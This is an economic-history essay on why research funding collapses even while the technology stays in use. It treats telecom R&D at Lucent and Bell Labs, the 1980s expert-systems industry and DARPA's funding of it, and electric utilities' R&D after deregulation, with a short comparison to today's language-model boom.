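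An essay in American Affairs makes a similar comparison with Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker. Ericsson's sales fell by 49% between 2001 and 2003, but it cut its R&D staff by only 34%. The essay credits a Swedish bank and the Wallenberg family, who held most of the votes and were willing to accept losses until the market recovered. Over the same two years Lucent's revenue fell by 60% and its R&D spending by 58%, but the R&D cut looks larger from that starting year because Lucent had just increased its R&D in 2001. Between 2000 and 2003 Lucent's revenue fell by 71% and its R&D by 53%, so it too cut research by less than its sales fell. Patient owners may well have helped Ericsson, but the comparison is weaker evidence for that than the essay suggests.

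AT&T's cuts had a different cause, because it was a carrier and lost telephone revenue rather than equipment orders. It reduced its support for research from close to $140 million in 2001 to below $60 million in 2004, which the National Research Council attributes to the drop in its traditional telecom revenue. Customers were communicating as much as ever, but they were making more of their calls on mobile phones and replacing other calls with email, and competition had pushed down the price of long-distance service.

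Venture capital for telecom companies fell the most, from nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000 to about $560 million a quarter two years later, and it stayed near that level into 2006. Little of this money had paid for research, so counting the whole fall as lost research funding would greatly exaggerate the loss. Venture investors want a return within the life of the fund, usually five to seven years, so the Council classes their money as funding for product development.

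### A fixed share of a falling revenue

R&D budgets pay mostly for developing products. Lucent spent far less on research, which it did at Bell Laboratories, inherited from AT&T. According to the National Research Council, Lucent continued to fund research there at roughly 1% of revenue, with some additional money from government contracts. The Council suggests that this might be considered best practice for a large equipment maker.

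A company that always spends 1% of its revenue on research gives that research no protection from a slump, because the research budget falls by the same percentage as revenue. One per cent of Lucent's revenue was about $289 million in 2000 and about $85 million in 2003, a fall of 71%. To keep spending $289 million in 2003, Lucent would have had to raise the share to 3.4%. Still, a fixed share is simple, increases research spending automatically in good years, and prevents a shrinking company from spending money it doesn't have.

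When demand is derived, the rule can make research shrink while the technology spreads. In the first example, where carriers buy only what they need, network use rises 25%, from 200 to 250 units, while orders fall from 100 to 50. If prices stay the same and the supplier spends 1% of its sales on research, its research budget falls by half that year.

Lucent spread the cuts to the rest of its R&D over a longer period, letting total R&D rise from 11% of revenue in 2000 to 19% in 2002. Managers who expect a market to recover have good reason to protect the products they hope to sell in it. If research, as distinct from product development, really stayed near 1% of revenue, it fell in line with revenue and shrank faster than product development did.

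### The levy that had paid for Bell Labs

For most of its history, Bell Labs drew on revenue from telephone service and did not depend on equipment sales. It belonged to the Bell System, the regulated monopoly that ran most of America's telephone network. From the laboratory's creation in 1925, most of the local Bell companies supported it with a levy on their telephone service revenue, approved by state regulators, so subscribers paid for the research through their bills. Over almost six decades, this money supported work on subjects including the transistor, the laser, information theory and fibre-optic communication.

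A levy on service is much steadier than a share of equipment sales. In the example where carriers build ahead, use of the network rises every year, from 200 to 488 units. If subscribers pay in proportion to their use, a 1% levy on their bills produces more money for research every year, including the three years in which the supplier receives no orders. The National Research Council likewise says that in the actual industry, suppliers' revenue depends on carriers' capital spending, which fluctuates far more than subscribers' fees.

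The government broke up the Bell System in 1984 after an antitrust case. The local companies became independent and stopped paying the levy, while AT&T kept the long-distance business, the equipment factories and most of Bell Labs. AT&T could still support research from its own service revenue, but it now had to compete with MCI and Sprint. In 1996 it spun off the equipment business as Lucent, along with about three-quarters of its researchers. Those researchers then depended on equipment sales, which a slump in network building would reduce.

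Competition also gave carriers a reason to leave research to others. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would save the country's carriers $30 million between them. A monopoly would receive the whole saving and would pay for the project. If five carriers of equal size share the market, each saves $6 million, so none will pay $10 million alone. Each would prefer to let another carrier pay, which economists call free-riding. Free-riding is especially common in telecommunications because networks must share some technology to work together, and a carrier can rarely keep improvements to that shared technology to itself.

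Carriers can avoid free-riding by sharing the cost of research. After the breakup, the regional companies formed a joint laboratory, Bellcore, and agreed to fund it for an initial period of about five to seven years. They later sold it to SAIC, and it had to look for other customers. Free-riding was not new, since MCI had done little research before 1984, but it became more serious because the monopoly that had been paying for everyone no longer existed.

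### How much of the decline the bust explains

Long after the breakup, there were still more researchers than before it. According to figures gathered by Michael Noll and reported by the National Research Council, the Bell companies had about 1,200 researchers in 1981, and their successors had about 1,920 in 1997. The number had fallen to 1,570 by 2001, before Lucent made its deepest R&D cuts. R&D spending at these companies rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. American consumer prices nearly doubled over that period, so if Noll did not adjust for inflation, spending hardly grew in real terms.

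The Council argues that the boom concealed the damage from the breakup. New carriers spent so much on equipment that suppliers could pay for research on roughly the old scale, and the weakness became obvious only when those orders stopped. This is plausible and would explain why a change made in 1984 appeared to do so little harm until 2001. But it is hard to test, because nobody can observe how research would have fared in the 1990s without the boom.

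The bust better explains the size and speed of the fall after 2001. Carriers had been competing for 17 years by then, and free-riding does not usually remove more than half of a large company's R&D budget in two years, whereas a collapse in orders can. American Affairs blames shareholder pressure, the 1996 Act, foreign industrial policy and antitrust enforcement, and suggests that antitrust was the main factor. Antitrust may have weakened the industry over decades, but it does not explain why Lucent's sales reached a record four years after it left AT&T and then collapsed.

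The breakup better explains why a slump in equipment orders could do so much harm to research. If telephone subscribers had still been paying for Bell Labs, a 40% cut in carriers' capital spending would not have directly reduced its budget. But the old levy on subscribers would not have been completely safe. AT&T still had subscribers, and it cut research by more than half when they paid it less. A levy on every carrier would have worked better than one on the old telephone companies, because customers were moving to mobile and broadband companies, almost none of which paid for long-term research. The United States had nearly 208 million mobile accounts by the end of 2005.

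Structural causes probably also explain much of why R&D spending failed to recover. Lucent's revenue grew by 7% in 2004 and 4% in 2005. Yet in the last three months of 2004, its sales were 3% higher than a year earlier and its R&D spending was 4% lower. By then Lucent was a much smaller company in a more competitive market, and its managers could no longer treat the low spending as a temporary response to an emergency. The work that survived at the former Bell laboratories had also become more short-term.

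### Whether the research moved elsewhere

Some of the research jobs that seemed to disappear had moved to other employers. Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* gives the company's 1999 revenue as $38.3 billion, while Lucent's later filings give $27.0 billion, leaving out businesses it had since sold or spun off. Those businesses took laboratories with them, including Agere's in microelectronics and Avaya's in office communications, so the fall in Bell Labs' staff from 30,000 to 8,000 after 1999, reported in the Lexington Institute's *Lucent’s Last Act Reflects Tech-Security Dilemma*, overstates how many research jobs were lost. Some prominent researchers also left industry for universities, where they hoped for more stable funding.

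Foreign companies also took over part of the work. Until AT&T was broken up in 1984, the local Bell companies bought most of their equipment from its factories, but afterwards they could choose other suppliers. According to American Affairs, Ericsson and Nortel both considered the breakup the main reason for their rapid growth in America. Customers who switched to Ericsson helped pay for its laboratories. Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, also gained market share as Lucent struggled. China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union were supporting telecom research because they considered the industry strategic.

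Of the 1,352 papers at two large communications conferences in 2005, American universities contributed 35%, Asia 25%, Europe 21%, and American companies less than 4%. Qualcomm, a wireless technology company, presented nine papers and Lucent six. Figures for a single year don't show how much research had moved, and companies may publish less while doing as much research, for example by filing patents. But these figures suggest that the field was still active and that American companies did only a small part of its published work.

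The American government did not make up for the companies' cuts. It had spent relatively little on telecom research while the Bell System paid for so much, and the National Research Council found that the government did not take over that role after the breakup. The Council also had great difficulty compiling definitive figures for total industry research, and it relied partly on testimony from researchers, who had an interest in more funding. Given the cuts at Lucent and AT&T, research at American telecom companies may well have fallen by half. The fall was probably smaller worldwide, since Ericsson kept about two-thirds of its R&D staff. The field therefore probably suffered a deep cut rather than a funding collapse.

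## Whether a useful product keeps its field funded: expert systems

Telecom researchers lost their budgets while people used networks more than ever, and something similar happened to expert systems research in the late 1980s. Some expert systems saved the companies that bought them a great deal of money. Most of the companies that sold the tools still failed or changed their business, and the Pentagon withdrew its support for the research. People kept using the method, but the field lost many of its funders and its name fell out of use.

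### One rule, and one program that paid

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and if–then rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. Stanford researchers wrote one, MYCIN, in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives one of MYCIN's rules: if a patient has meningitis, the stained culture showed no organisms, the infection may be bacterial and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a cause.

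To apply the rule, the program works backwards from a suspected organism. It finds the rules that conclude *Pseudomonas* is present and checks their conditions one by one. If the record doesn't mention burns, the program prompts the doctor for an answer. When all four conditions hold, *Pseudomonas* becomes one of the organisms that the treatment may need to cover. MYCIN's choices were about as accurate as a physician's.

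The engine would work equally well in another subject, but only with a new set of rules. MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years to produce, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002), a history of the Pentagon's main AI programme of the 1980s. That is more than two weeks of work per rule, and none of those rules would be useful in a system for configuring computers.

XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold minicomputers in many combinations of parts and needed to turn each customer's order into a working machine. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version in 1980. By the mid-1980s, DEC estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year.

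DEC also had to keep rewriting the rules, because its products kept changing. Edward Feigenbaum, who led Stanford's work on expert systems, put the cost of this at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. He gave the figure in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a recorded discussion among industry pioneers. The savings were therefore about 15 times the upkeep. The savings figure is DEC's own estimate and the upkeep figure is a recollection from decades later, but XCON would have been well worth maintaining even if DEC had overstated the savings threefold.

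Very little of this benefit reached AI research. DEC kept the savings, and it paid the people who maintained XCON to describe new DEC products, not to find better methods of reasoning. Partly to advance its own AI research, DEC did pay $2 million in 1984, or about 18 days of XCON's savings, for a tenth of Carnegie Group, a company McDermott founded with three colleagues.

### Who was buying

Industry invested around $1 billion in expert systems in 1985, according to typical estimates reported in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares that boom with the present one. Companies that specialized in expert systems earned far less than this.

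| Yearly amount, mid-1980s | $ million |
|---|---|
| Industry investment in expert systems, 1985 (Senator) | about 1,000 |
| Sales of expert systems, 1985 (Phillips) | 74 |
| Sales of Lisp machines, 1985 (Phillips) | 85 |
| Planned Pentagon support for AI under its new programme (Roland) | 44 |

The sales figures add up to less than a sixth of the investment. Large companies such as IBM, DEC and General Motors probably spent much of the rest on building systems for themselves. The numbers are rough, and Phillips warns that reputable magazines published very different ones for the same year. Still, anyone who reads the $1 billion as revenue from customers will greatly overestimate how much the AI companies had for research.

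Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group led the market for tools. They mainly sold shells, expert systems with an engine but no knowledge. Teknowledge charged $12,000 for its cheaper shell, and IntelliCorp charged $60,000 for KEE. Many customers ran such software on Lisp machines, workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Symbolics, founded by people from MIT's AI laboratory, had 58% of the market for these machines in 1986. Its rivals were Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox.

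Research laboratories bought most of the specialised hardware, according to Senator. The software went to a wider range of customers, but many of them were only trying it out. Brad Allen, who had worked at Inference, told the Computer History Museum meeting that the company was selling a million dollars' worth a month soon after its first release, "but it was an illusion because it was all early adopters". Feigenbaum remembered selling to corporate research groups and then being unable to get further. When IntelliCorp tried to expand from Shell's research group to the department that ran Shell's business computers, the manager there refused to put Lisp on the machines.

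Some customers used expert systems every day. American Express used one to help decide whether to approve card purchases, and the gain in productivity alone gave it a return of 45–67% a year. Teknowledge built a system to look for fraud at General Motors dealers. But few of the expert systems of the 1980s got beyond a prototype, according to Phillips. A shell cost the same whether it was used for a trial or for routine work, so dividing revenue between the two is a matter of judgement. Most Lisp-machine revenue came from research, and most shell revenue probably came from research and trials combined.

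Much of the work at expert systems companies was consulting. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge got half of its sales from services and only a quarter from software. Custom applications made up 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986. Consulting can be profitable, but each new contract needs more staff, whereas another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. Consulting therefore left less money for research than the same sales of software would have.

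The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, accounted for much of the demand. It funded the university laboratories that wanted Lisp machines, and it hired the tool companies directly. IntelliCorp won a $1.3 million contract in 1984, just after releasing KEE and nearly running out of money, and later received another $2.8 million over five years. Teknowledge's first contract was worth $1.8 million over two years. DARPA was therefore supplying much of the commercial revenue that was supposed to pay for research, so a cut at the agency would reduce both revenue and research funding.

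### How the market fell

The hardware companies failed first. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987, but general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun were improving quickly and could also run Lisp software. Tom Knight, who had helped design the original Lisp machine at MIT, considered the Symbolics machine much better than Sun's but about twice as expensive. Sun could also spread its development costs over many more customers. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, and Symbolics followed in January 1993.

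Cheap workstations explain why these companies failed, but not why expert systems lost favour. If anything, they should have helped expert systems, because a customer could now run the same kind of program for half the money.

A more serious problem was that customers who bought a shell to avoid writing an inference engine still had to find specialists, draw out what they knew, turn it into rules and keep the rules up to date. When Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America, the reply was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Experienced builders could do this work fairly quickly, but most customers had nobody with those skills. The first prototype for American Express, with 520 rules, took six months, though it needed a lot of help from Inference.

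A finished system also had to exchange data with the company's other software, little of which was written in Lisp. The task it automated might be only a small part of someone's job. Senator points out that even a perfect diagnostic program would not save doctors much time, because they spend little of their day on diagnosis.

Sales were disappointing mainly compared with what investors had expected. In 1986, forecasts of the AI market for 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, while Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million. When Teknowledge listed its shares in March 1986, investors paid 81 times its yearly operating earnings. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million. IntelliCorp made a profit of almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, but had no profitable year in the following decade. Both companies still had customers when their trouble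 started, but they had built their businesses for a much larger market.

DARPA was slower to lose confidence. In October 1986 Allen Sears, who managed its expert-systems work, asked for $5.4 million to continue Teknowledge's project for two more years. On his recommendation, the agency also renewed IntelliCorp's contract despite a tight budget. Then in September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the office in charge of this work.

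Roland traces the change of mood that followed to the wider computer industry, especially commercial AI. The market for Lisp machines was collapsing, and companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were not delivering products as fast as their venture capitalists had expected. This is a serious problem for the argument that customers can support a field if public funders lose interest. DARPA lost interest partly because the companies were doing badly, so both sources of support failed together. The business press also reported the companies' bankruptcies, publicity that a field without products would have avoided.

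### How far research budgets fell

DARPA's decisions mattered more than any company's, because it supplied most of America's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Strategic Computing, its large 1980s programme, combined work on faster computers and AI software with three military applications, including a driverless vehicle. In 1984 Pentagon officials told Congress that the programme's funding would rise from $50 million to $95 million in a year, according to a trade-press article reposted in Newman's *DOD Strategic Computing to get $95M in Funding* (1984). DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

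Only part of this was for AI. Roland reports that the programme was to raise DARPA's yearly support for AI from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer worried that the agency would have more money than scientists. Expert systems received a small part of the AI money. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, says that DARPA's funding for them rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988 before the agency cut it to $3 million for 1989 and 1990. This is a secondary account, so its figures are less certain than Roland's.

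If they are right, the cut was 42%, or a little under half after inflation, which is just short of a funding collapse. It also affected only a small number of contracts. Sears had asked for $2.7 million a year for Teknowledge alone, more than half of what DARPA spent on all expert systems in 1988. Expert systems lost $2.2 million, or 5% of the $44 million planned for AI, so AI research as a whole would have collapsed only if there were much larger cuts elsewhere. KubeDojo reports that DARPA's overall budgets for AI and robotics began to fall in 1987, and that some of the money moved from machine intelligence to high-performance computing.

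One useful product may have limited the damage. Brian McCune, a military contractor, told the Computer History Museum meeting that in 1989 officials discussed whether to end all the AI funding. They decided to continue it after someone pointed out that a single logistics program had saved the Defense Department enough money to pay for all its AI research for 25 years. McCune had an interest in this story and told it three decades later. DARPA belongs to the Defense Department, so the organisation that saved the money also paid for the research. DEC, by contrast, was not responsible for funding the field that had produced XCON.

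Other governments were also spending heavily on AI. Japan's government, universities and companies began the Fifth Generation project in the early 1980s and aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Britain responded to it in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which government and industry paid for jointly, after a decade of thin support following the Lighthill report. Alvey also covered chips, software engineering and speech technology, so only part of its budget was AI funding. Neither government was waiting for sales of expert systems to pay for the research. DARPA also used the Japanese project to argue for more money.

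At the Computer History Museum meeting, Feigenbaum rejected the idea that American funding fell because Japan stopped looking dangerous, since DARPA had supported AI long before anyone feared Japan. He recalled Steve Lukasik, an early director of the agency, drawing the budget of a typical project, which started high and reached zero after five years, and then drawing a horizontal line for AI. The timing also counts against the explanation. The Fifth Generation project did not meet all its goals, and Japan's economy was in trouble by the early 1990s, but Schwartz had arrived several years earlier, in 1987.

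### How the technique outlived its field

Expert systems didn't disappear when the companies failed. In the mid-1980s, some employees of the database company Oracle attended Feigenbaum's day-long tutorial. By the afternoon coffee break, they had told him they could put the technique in their own product and didn't need the AI companies. Senator confirms that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other databases.

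Putting expert-system rules inside existing databases made good sense for customers. Several employees handle an airline reservation over several days, and the database keeps track of it. A rule that checks the reservation is most useful inside that database. A stand-alone expert system would need its own copy of the data, and someone would have to keep both copies up to date.

Rules also became a business of their own. Banks and government agencies already had manuals full of procedures, which were much easier to turn into rules than a specialist's judgement. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry, recalled that the bank Wells Fargo once had a team of about 300 working on such rules. According to Harmon, the software came from old expert-systems vendors that had found a new market and now called their products "business rules".

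When expert-system techniques were absorbed into other products, the revenue went to the companies that sold those products. A company selling a database that included rules had good reason to improve its database but little reason to pay for research on how machines should represent knowledge. Some of what the field had learned also became harder to access, because when a larger company bought a small AI firm, the firm's knowledge could stay inside the larger company, where graduate students could not learn from it.

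In 1989 the main American AI association started a second conference, open only to systems already in use. Six of its 30 papers that year had "expert" in the title, and five of 16 still did in 1993. During the same period, according to Senator, expert systems vanished from the titles at the association's research conference. This fits the other evidence that people kept using expert systems after researchers had moved to other subjects, though titles are a crude measure because authors follow fashion and may describe the same work in new words.

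Researchers had a financial reason to rename their work. After a bust, according to Senator, grant proposals avoid the term "AI" and use "decision support" or "optimization" instead. This makes it hard to measure how much research the field lost. A count of AI grants would show a loss even if a laboratory had kept its staff and only renamed its project. But the loss was real if the laboratory dropped the project and moved its staff to database work, even though they all kept their jobs.

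### One approach or the whole field

On a milder reading of the late 1980s, one approach to AI lost its funding while the others carried on. In 1988 DARPA proposed an eight-year, $390 million research programme on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It would have cost about $49 million a year, more than the agency had planned to spend on all of AI under Strategic Computing. One of DARPA's office directors announced that "the future of machine intelligence is not AI", which suggests that the agency still wanted intelligent machines but was abandoning the term "AI" and the rule-based method.

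Researchers were also pursuing other approaches. Case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past cases, was a leading topic at the research conference in 1990. Statistical learning was beginning to come out of the laboratories, and researchers hoped it would let programs learn the knowledge that people had found hard to write down. Funders still supported work on specific problems such as image understanding and language.

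This evidence is inconclusive. The $390 million was a proposal and may not all have been spent, and a method can be popular at conferences while total funding is falling. Senator himself holds that both research funding and commercial investment fell significantly, although he gives no yearly budgets for the period.

The best evidence would be a table of yearly research spending from about 1984 to 1995, adjusted for inflation and covering DARPA, the other public funders and company laboratories. The table would need to group projects by the work researchers did rather than by what they called it. If only expert systems lost funding, spending on them would fall sharply while the total stayed fairly level. In a general funding collapse, spending on vision, speech and learning would also fall. Tracking individual researchers would help too, because total spending could stay steady even if many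 of them had to abandon their subject.

On the available evidence, the milder reading is probably closer to the truth for AI as a whole, at least if an AI winter means a funding collapse. The best-documented cut took just under half of a small part of DARPA's AI spending. People who had spent ten years on expert systems fared much worse. Within about three years, their field lost its suppliers and its standing with its main funder, and the companies that kept using their methods had no need to hire them.

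### Senator's comparison with the present boom

Senator sees large language models as another way of capturing knowledge. People wrote the rules of an expert system by hand, whereas a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He finds the same excitement in both booms but much more money in this one, with corporate AI investment above $252 billion in 2024. Prices have nearly tripled since 1985, so after inflation that is closer to 90 times the earlier figure than 250 times, and the two totals may not include the same things. He also counts 264 papers with language models in their titles at the 2025 research conference, up from two in 2023. These counts show how fast interest grew, but not what share of all AI research concerns language models.

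The comparison is weakest on getting knowledge into the system, which was the worst problem for expert systems. A shell was empty when the customer bought it, while a language model already contains a great deal of general knowledge and is useful on the first day. A company may still have to connect the model to its own data and check its answers, which can be expensive, but it doesn't have to interview specialists for months before it gets any answers. The hardware is also different. Lisp machines were a small product that research laboratories bought, and Senator notes that today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and work alongside other computing equipment. A cheaper general-purpose machine is therefore less likely to ruin the chips' makers as Sun ruined Symbolics.

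The comparison is more useful for understanding how booms end. Senator describes three endings. In disillusionment, a technology fails to meet inflated expectations, and both investment and research funding dry up. In realism, the boom fades slowly as people learn what the technology is good for and use it as one component among others. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He places expert systems under disillusionment and hopes that language models will follow the path of realism and become "just another tool".

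But expert systems also became just another tool. They were built into databases and business software, where they did the limited jobs that suited them, which is how Senator describes realism. The technique stayed in use even though its research field lost funding. So realism may be the best outcome for customers, as Senator believes, without being safe for researchers. If language models became an ordinary part of office software, the effect on research would depend on whether the companies earning the revenue still wanted better models.

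## Whether profitable firms have reason to keep researching: electricity, antibiotics and semiconductors

In the early 1990s, American electric utilities had some of the safest revenue of any business, because each was the main or only supplier in its area and its customers could hardly give up electricity. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from Congress's auditors, reports that utilities cut their R&D spending by about a third between 1993 and 1996. Since they could easily have afforded to continue, the cuts are a good test of the third premise, that the firms earning the revenue have reason to spend it on further research.

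### What a firm gains from research

A profit-maximising firm should pay for a research project if the extra profit it expects to keep is larger than the cost. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm would earn if it invested in R&D and what it would earn if it didn't. A large profit helps a firm afford research, but gives it no reason to do the research if the profit would be almost as large without it.

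Appropriability is the extent to which a firm can keep the gain from its research. The classic account, Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), cites a 1959 paper by Richard Nelson as taking a similar view. Arrow treats research as the production of information, which costs a lot to discover and very little to copy. A firm reveals some of this information whenever it uses it in a product, and employees take more with them when they change jobs. Selling the information is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

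Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, a firm runs elaborate tests and discovers that a metal resists high heat. A second inventor hears of this, tests chemically related metals and finds a better one. The second inventor has used the first firm's discovery, but a patent system that made inventors pay for every earlier discovery they built on would be impossibly complicated. Arrow concluded that private firms would do less research than society needs.

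### The replacement effect

Arrow also argued that a secure monopoly has a weaker motive to invent than a firm in a competitive industry. Suppose a monopoly earns $100 million a year from its product and could earn $120 million by developing a better one. The new product would replace the old one, so the monopoly would gain only $20 million. A newcomer that took over the market with the better product would gain the full $120 million. If the research cost the equivalent of $50 million a year, the newcomer would do it and the monopoly would not. Shapiro (2012) notes in *Competition and Innovation* that the economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect.

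Arrow's own model concerns inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and an invention would reduce this to $50. Customers would buy 40 units at a price of $60, and one fewer for each dollar increase.

- In a competitive industry the price is $60, and firms sell 40 units. The inventor can charge them $10 for each unit they make with the new method, and earns $400.
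- A monopoly sells 20 units at $80 and makes a profit of $400. With the invention it would sell 25 units at $75 and make $625, so it gains $225.

An invention that cost $300 would therefore be worth making in the competitive industry but not in the monopoly. The monopoly gains less because it keeps its price high and so sells fewer units on which to save money.

The comparison assumes that the inventor can charge every firm that uses the invention. Arrow acknowledged that a monopoly might find it easier to keep the value of its research, and that this could offset some of the replacement effect. The ranking is also less certain for new products than for cheaper production methods. Gilbert points out that a monopoly can sell the old and new products side by side to different customers. In the *Product Innovation Incentives* model, a monopoly has a stronger motive to innovate than a firm that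 would have to compete with the old product, provided that the new product is better.

### When a newcomer threatens the market

Arrow's monopoly has no potential competitors. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an established firm facing a possible entrant may have the stronger motive to do research, because it has more to lose. Suppose a newcomer with a better product would earn $70 million and leave the established firm with $30 million. Their combined $100 million would be less than the $120 million that one firm could make from both products, because competition would push prices down.

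| $ million a year | Profit without the invention | Profit with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly that nobody can challenge | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Established firm, if a newcomer would otherwise invent | 30 | 120 | 90 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The established firm earns $100 million today whether or not a newcomer threatens to enter. The threat reduces what the firm would earn if it did nothing, so its gain from the invention rises from $20 million to $90 million. It would now outbid the newcomer for the invention, and might do so even if it were worse at research.

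In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that this result depends on an unstated assumption that firms cannot sell patents. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research can win the patent and sell it to the established firm at any price between $70 million and $90 million, and both firms gain. The established firm keeps its monopoly, but the newcomer does the research. A field can therefore survive even if the firms with the revenue do little research, as long as they are willing to buy the results.

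A threat of entry may also produce less research than the table suggests. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead in models like Gilbert and Newbery's lets the leading firm behave as a monopolist and still keep its rival out. The rival doesn't enter because it knows it would lose the race, so the leader has no need to hurry. The leader faces more pressure if rivals have a realistic chance of overtaking it.

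Shapiro combines these arguments into two conditions, neither of which concerns how much the firm sells now. Firms have reason to innovate if offering customers something better would win or protect profitable sales, which he calls contestability, and if rivals cannot quickly copy the improvement.

### Electricity: secure sales and shrinking research

Before the 1990s, American utilities didn't need to worry about either condition. State regulators set their prices, let them recover the cost of research from customers, and allowed them a fixed rate of return on approved projects. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by sharing its research with one in Texas, because the two did not compete.

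Most of the sharing went through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the industry set up in 1972. According to an appendix on EPRI in the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, the industry was responding to a proposal in Congress for a federal research organisation funded by a tax on electricity bills. EPRI's members paid dues based on their size and received all the results. At EPRI's peak, they owned about 90% of America's generating capacity.

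Congress began to open the wholesale market to competition in 1992, and in April 1996 federal regulators ordered utilities to let other producers use their transmission lines. Utilities' R&D fell from about $710 million in 1993 to $476 million in 1996, in 1995 dollars. Contributions to EPRI dropped from $424 million to $300 million between 1994 and 1996. Of the 80 utilities GAO contacted, 12 had left EPRI in those two years. Research managers at 38 expected further cuts, and only two expected increases.

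The managers said their companies were cutting costs wherever they could to prepare for competition. Most of the companies had not yet faced much of it. In March 1998, households and businesses in the first states to restructure were only beginning to choose their suppliers. Sanyal and Cohen (2009), in *Powering Progress*, likewise found that American utilities cut R&D significantly in the earliest stages of restructuring, or even when they expected it.

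Utilities could still afford research, but they had much less reason to pay for it. They spent only about 0.3% of their 1994 revenue on R&D. At that rate, a utility with $1 billion of sales would spend $3 million a year, and cutting that by a third would save $1 million.

The reforms reduced appropriability as well as increasing competition, so the fall in utilities' research doesn't necessarily contradict Arrow. A utility could no longer count on passing the cost of research on to its customers, and its neighbours had become potential rivals. As the National Academies' appendix puts it, "a particular improvement may be of greater value to a competitor". Electricity is also the same whoever generates it, so a utility can't attract customers by inventing a better kind. It can only try to produce it more cheaply, and its rivals can often buy the same equipment. According to Issues in Science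 and Technology's *Research Support for the Power Industry*, the efficient gas turbines that made the new competition possible came from aircraft engines, not utilities' laboratories.

EPRI responded by letting members choose which projects to support, and companies that did not pay for a project no longer received its results. Only about 10% of members kept supporting most of the programme. Some research managers suggested to GAO that research be funded by a small charge on all electricity entering the grid, so that companies could not gain an advantage by refusing to pay. A somewhat similar charge on gas flowing through interstate pipelines already funded the gas industry's research institute.

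### How large the decline was, and what caused it

Nemet and Kammen compiled a longer series in *U.S. energy research and development* (2007). Sterlacchini presents it alongside figures for Europe in *Energy R&D in Private and State-owned Utilities* (2010).

| After inflation | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2004 | Change, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private energy R&D (2002 dollars) | $3.52bn | $2.05bn | $1.48bn | $0.99bn | −72% |
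| US public energy R&D (2002 dollars) | $3.55bn | $3.40bn | $3.05bn | $3.35bn | −6% |
| EU electricity suppliers' R&D (2004 euros) | €2.82bn | €2.52bn | €1.94bn | €1.06bn | −62% |

Sterlacchini describes the American decline as one in utilities' research, but the series is several times larger than GAO's figures for utilities, so it must cover other energy companies too. The exact size of the fall is also uncertain. Kammen and Nemet's earlier article, *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), put it at 50% between 1991 and 2003. Either figure is large enough to count as a funding collapse in private energy research. Public and private spending together fell by 39%, a deep cut.

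Part of the American decline may have had nothing to do with competition. Oil and gas companies had their own reasons to cut research, and cheap energy makes new energy technology less valuable. The best evidence that the reforms mattered is that spending fell at different times in different places, roughly when each reformed its market. American spending fell most steeply between 1990 and 1995, around the time of the 1992 law. European suppliers cut research most between 2000 and 2004, after their markets had begun to open in 1999. In Japan, the electricity industry's R&D spending rose by 17% in the early 1990s, before adjusting for inflation, and began to fall only after a reform law in 1995.

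State ownership seems to have helped sustain R&D. Sterlacchini compared ten large electricity companies between 2000 and 2007 and found that only three had not reduced their R&D: EDF in France, Vattenfall in Sweden and Hydro-Québec in Canada. All three were state-owned. They also had the best operating margins, so continuing to do research had not made them unprofitable. However, the sample is small, and a growing company can maintain its R&D budget while spending a smaller share of its sales on research. Sterlacchini later found that EDF's R&D had halved as a share of its sales over seven years.

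Some of the old research may have been wasteful. A utility that can charge customers for its laboratory has little reason to check whether the laboratory is useful, and one British electricity executive compared such laboratories to universities doing purely academic work. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, accept that spending may have been too high before the reforms and that the decline may partly reflect greater efficiency. They are still concerned because R&D fell much faster than utilities' other costs. Whether the work was useful makes little difference to the researchers, since the laboratory closes either way.

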